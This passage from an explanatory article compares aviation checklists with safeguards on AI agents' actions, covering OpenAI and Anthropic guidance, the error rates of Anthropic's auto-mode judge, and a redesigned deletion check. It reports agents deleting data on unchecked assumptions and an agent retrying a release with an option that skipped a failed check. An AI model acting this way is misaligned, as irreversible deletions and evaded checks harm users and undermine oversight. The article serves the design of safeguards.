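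Much of the table matches published guidance, though developers did not derive that guidance from aviation. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can make the scaffold pause for a check. With this design, the scaffold starts the check, and harmless calls don't trigger one.

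In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) also tells the model itself to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions when appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This approach requires the agent to notice that its choice of accounts is an assumption, which the shop's agent did not do. A gate on the delete tool would stop the command whether or not the agent noticed.

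Anthropic's guidance is closer to the redesigned check. The judge in auto mode has more than 20 default rules for blocking, which cover:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security
- acting on untrusted material
- bypassing reviews or affecting other people's work

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to a person, or stops if nobody is there. For deletions, this is safer than JevAct's limit, which stops the checks but lets the agent keep trying.

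In an early evaluation, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted vague consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite its history. This supports asking the employee to approve a database name and a number of accounts instead of relying on the original request.

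Anthropic later gave the judge more information about the environment. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, for example, the judge now sees the current state of the files, which is a fresh reading in the sense used above. After these changes, the judge missed 7 per cent of the attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12 per cent. Several things changed at once, and Anthropic had seen some of the attacks beforehand, so the improvement does not show how much the fresh readings helped.

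The redesign includes two measures that do not appear in Anthropic's accounts. It repeats the check if the state changes after approval, and it sends planted commands to confirm that the judge is still running. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The case against the analogy

An airline crew can calculate the correct flap setting for a takeoff before leaving the gate, but an agent told to "clear out the expired trial accounts" has no such setting to look up. OpenAI's guide compares a conventional rules engine to a checklist and an agent to a "seasoned investigator", and recommends agents for work where fixed rules have failed. If that is right, the errors that matter are errors of judgement, which a checklist cannot list in advance. The JevAct results support this. In a sample of 260 logged database changes, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those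 failed none of the questions derived from the policy, because the questions did not cover what the user had asked for.

Agents also react to a block differently from pilots. A crew that finds its flaps retracted extends them, but an agent may look for another way to reach its goal. Anthropic describes an agent that failed a check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. The agents behind the "verifier tax" behaved similarly. Cockpit checklists work only because pilots want them to, so copying them could give developers too much confidence in the safeguard.

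These are good reasons not to expect a checklist to make an agent's plan sensible, but the redesigned list checks the action, not the plan. The shop's agent can receive many different requests, while the conditions for a permanent deletion stay much the same: the right database, a backup the agent can't reach, and a person who has seen what will be deleted. The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions violated conditions of this kind. In the JevAct sample, 59 of the 101 wrong changes failed a question, and the employee checks the actual records to catch errors like the other 42.

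An agent's tendency to find another route is a stronger objection, and rewording the checklist would not answer it. The shop's agent therefore needs a login that cannot delete by any other means. Pilots have no equivalent restriction because they need access to the flaps, engines and brakes.

The analogy is also weak as evidence. Degani and Wiener offered their untested guidelines as considerations for each airline, not as specifications. Research on agents is not much stronger: Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest rating for certainty. The cockpit rules can suggest what to test, and a developer can test them before relying on them. Unlike an airline with its crews, the shop could run its agent a thousand times on a copy of the database, with and without each item, and count the wrong deletions.
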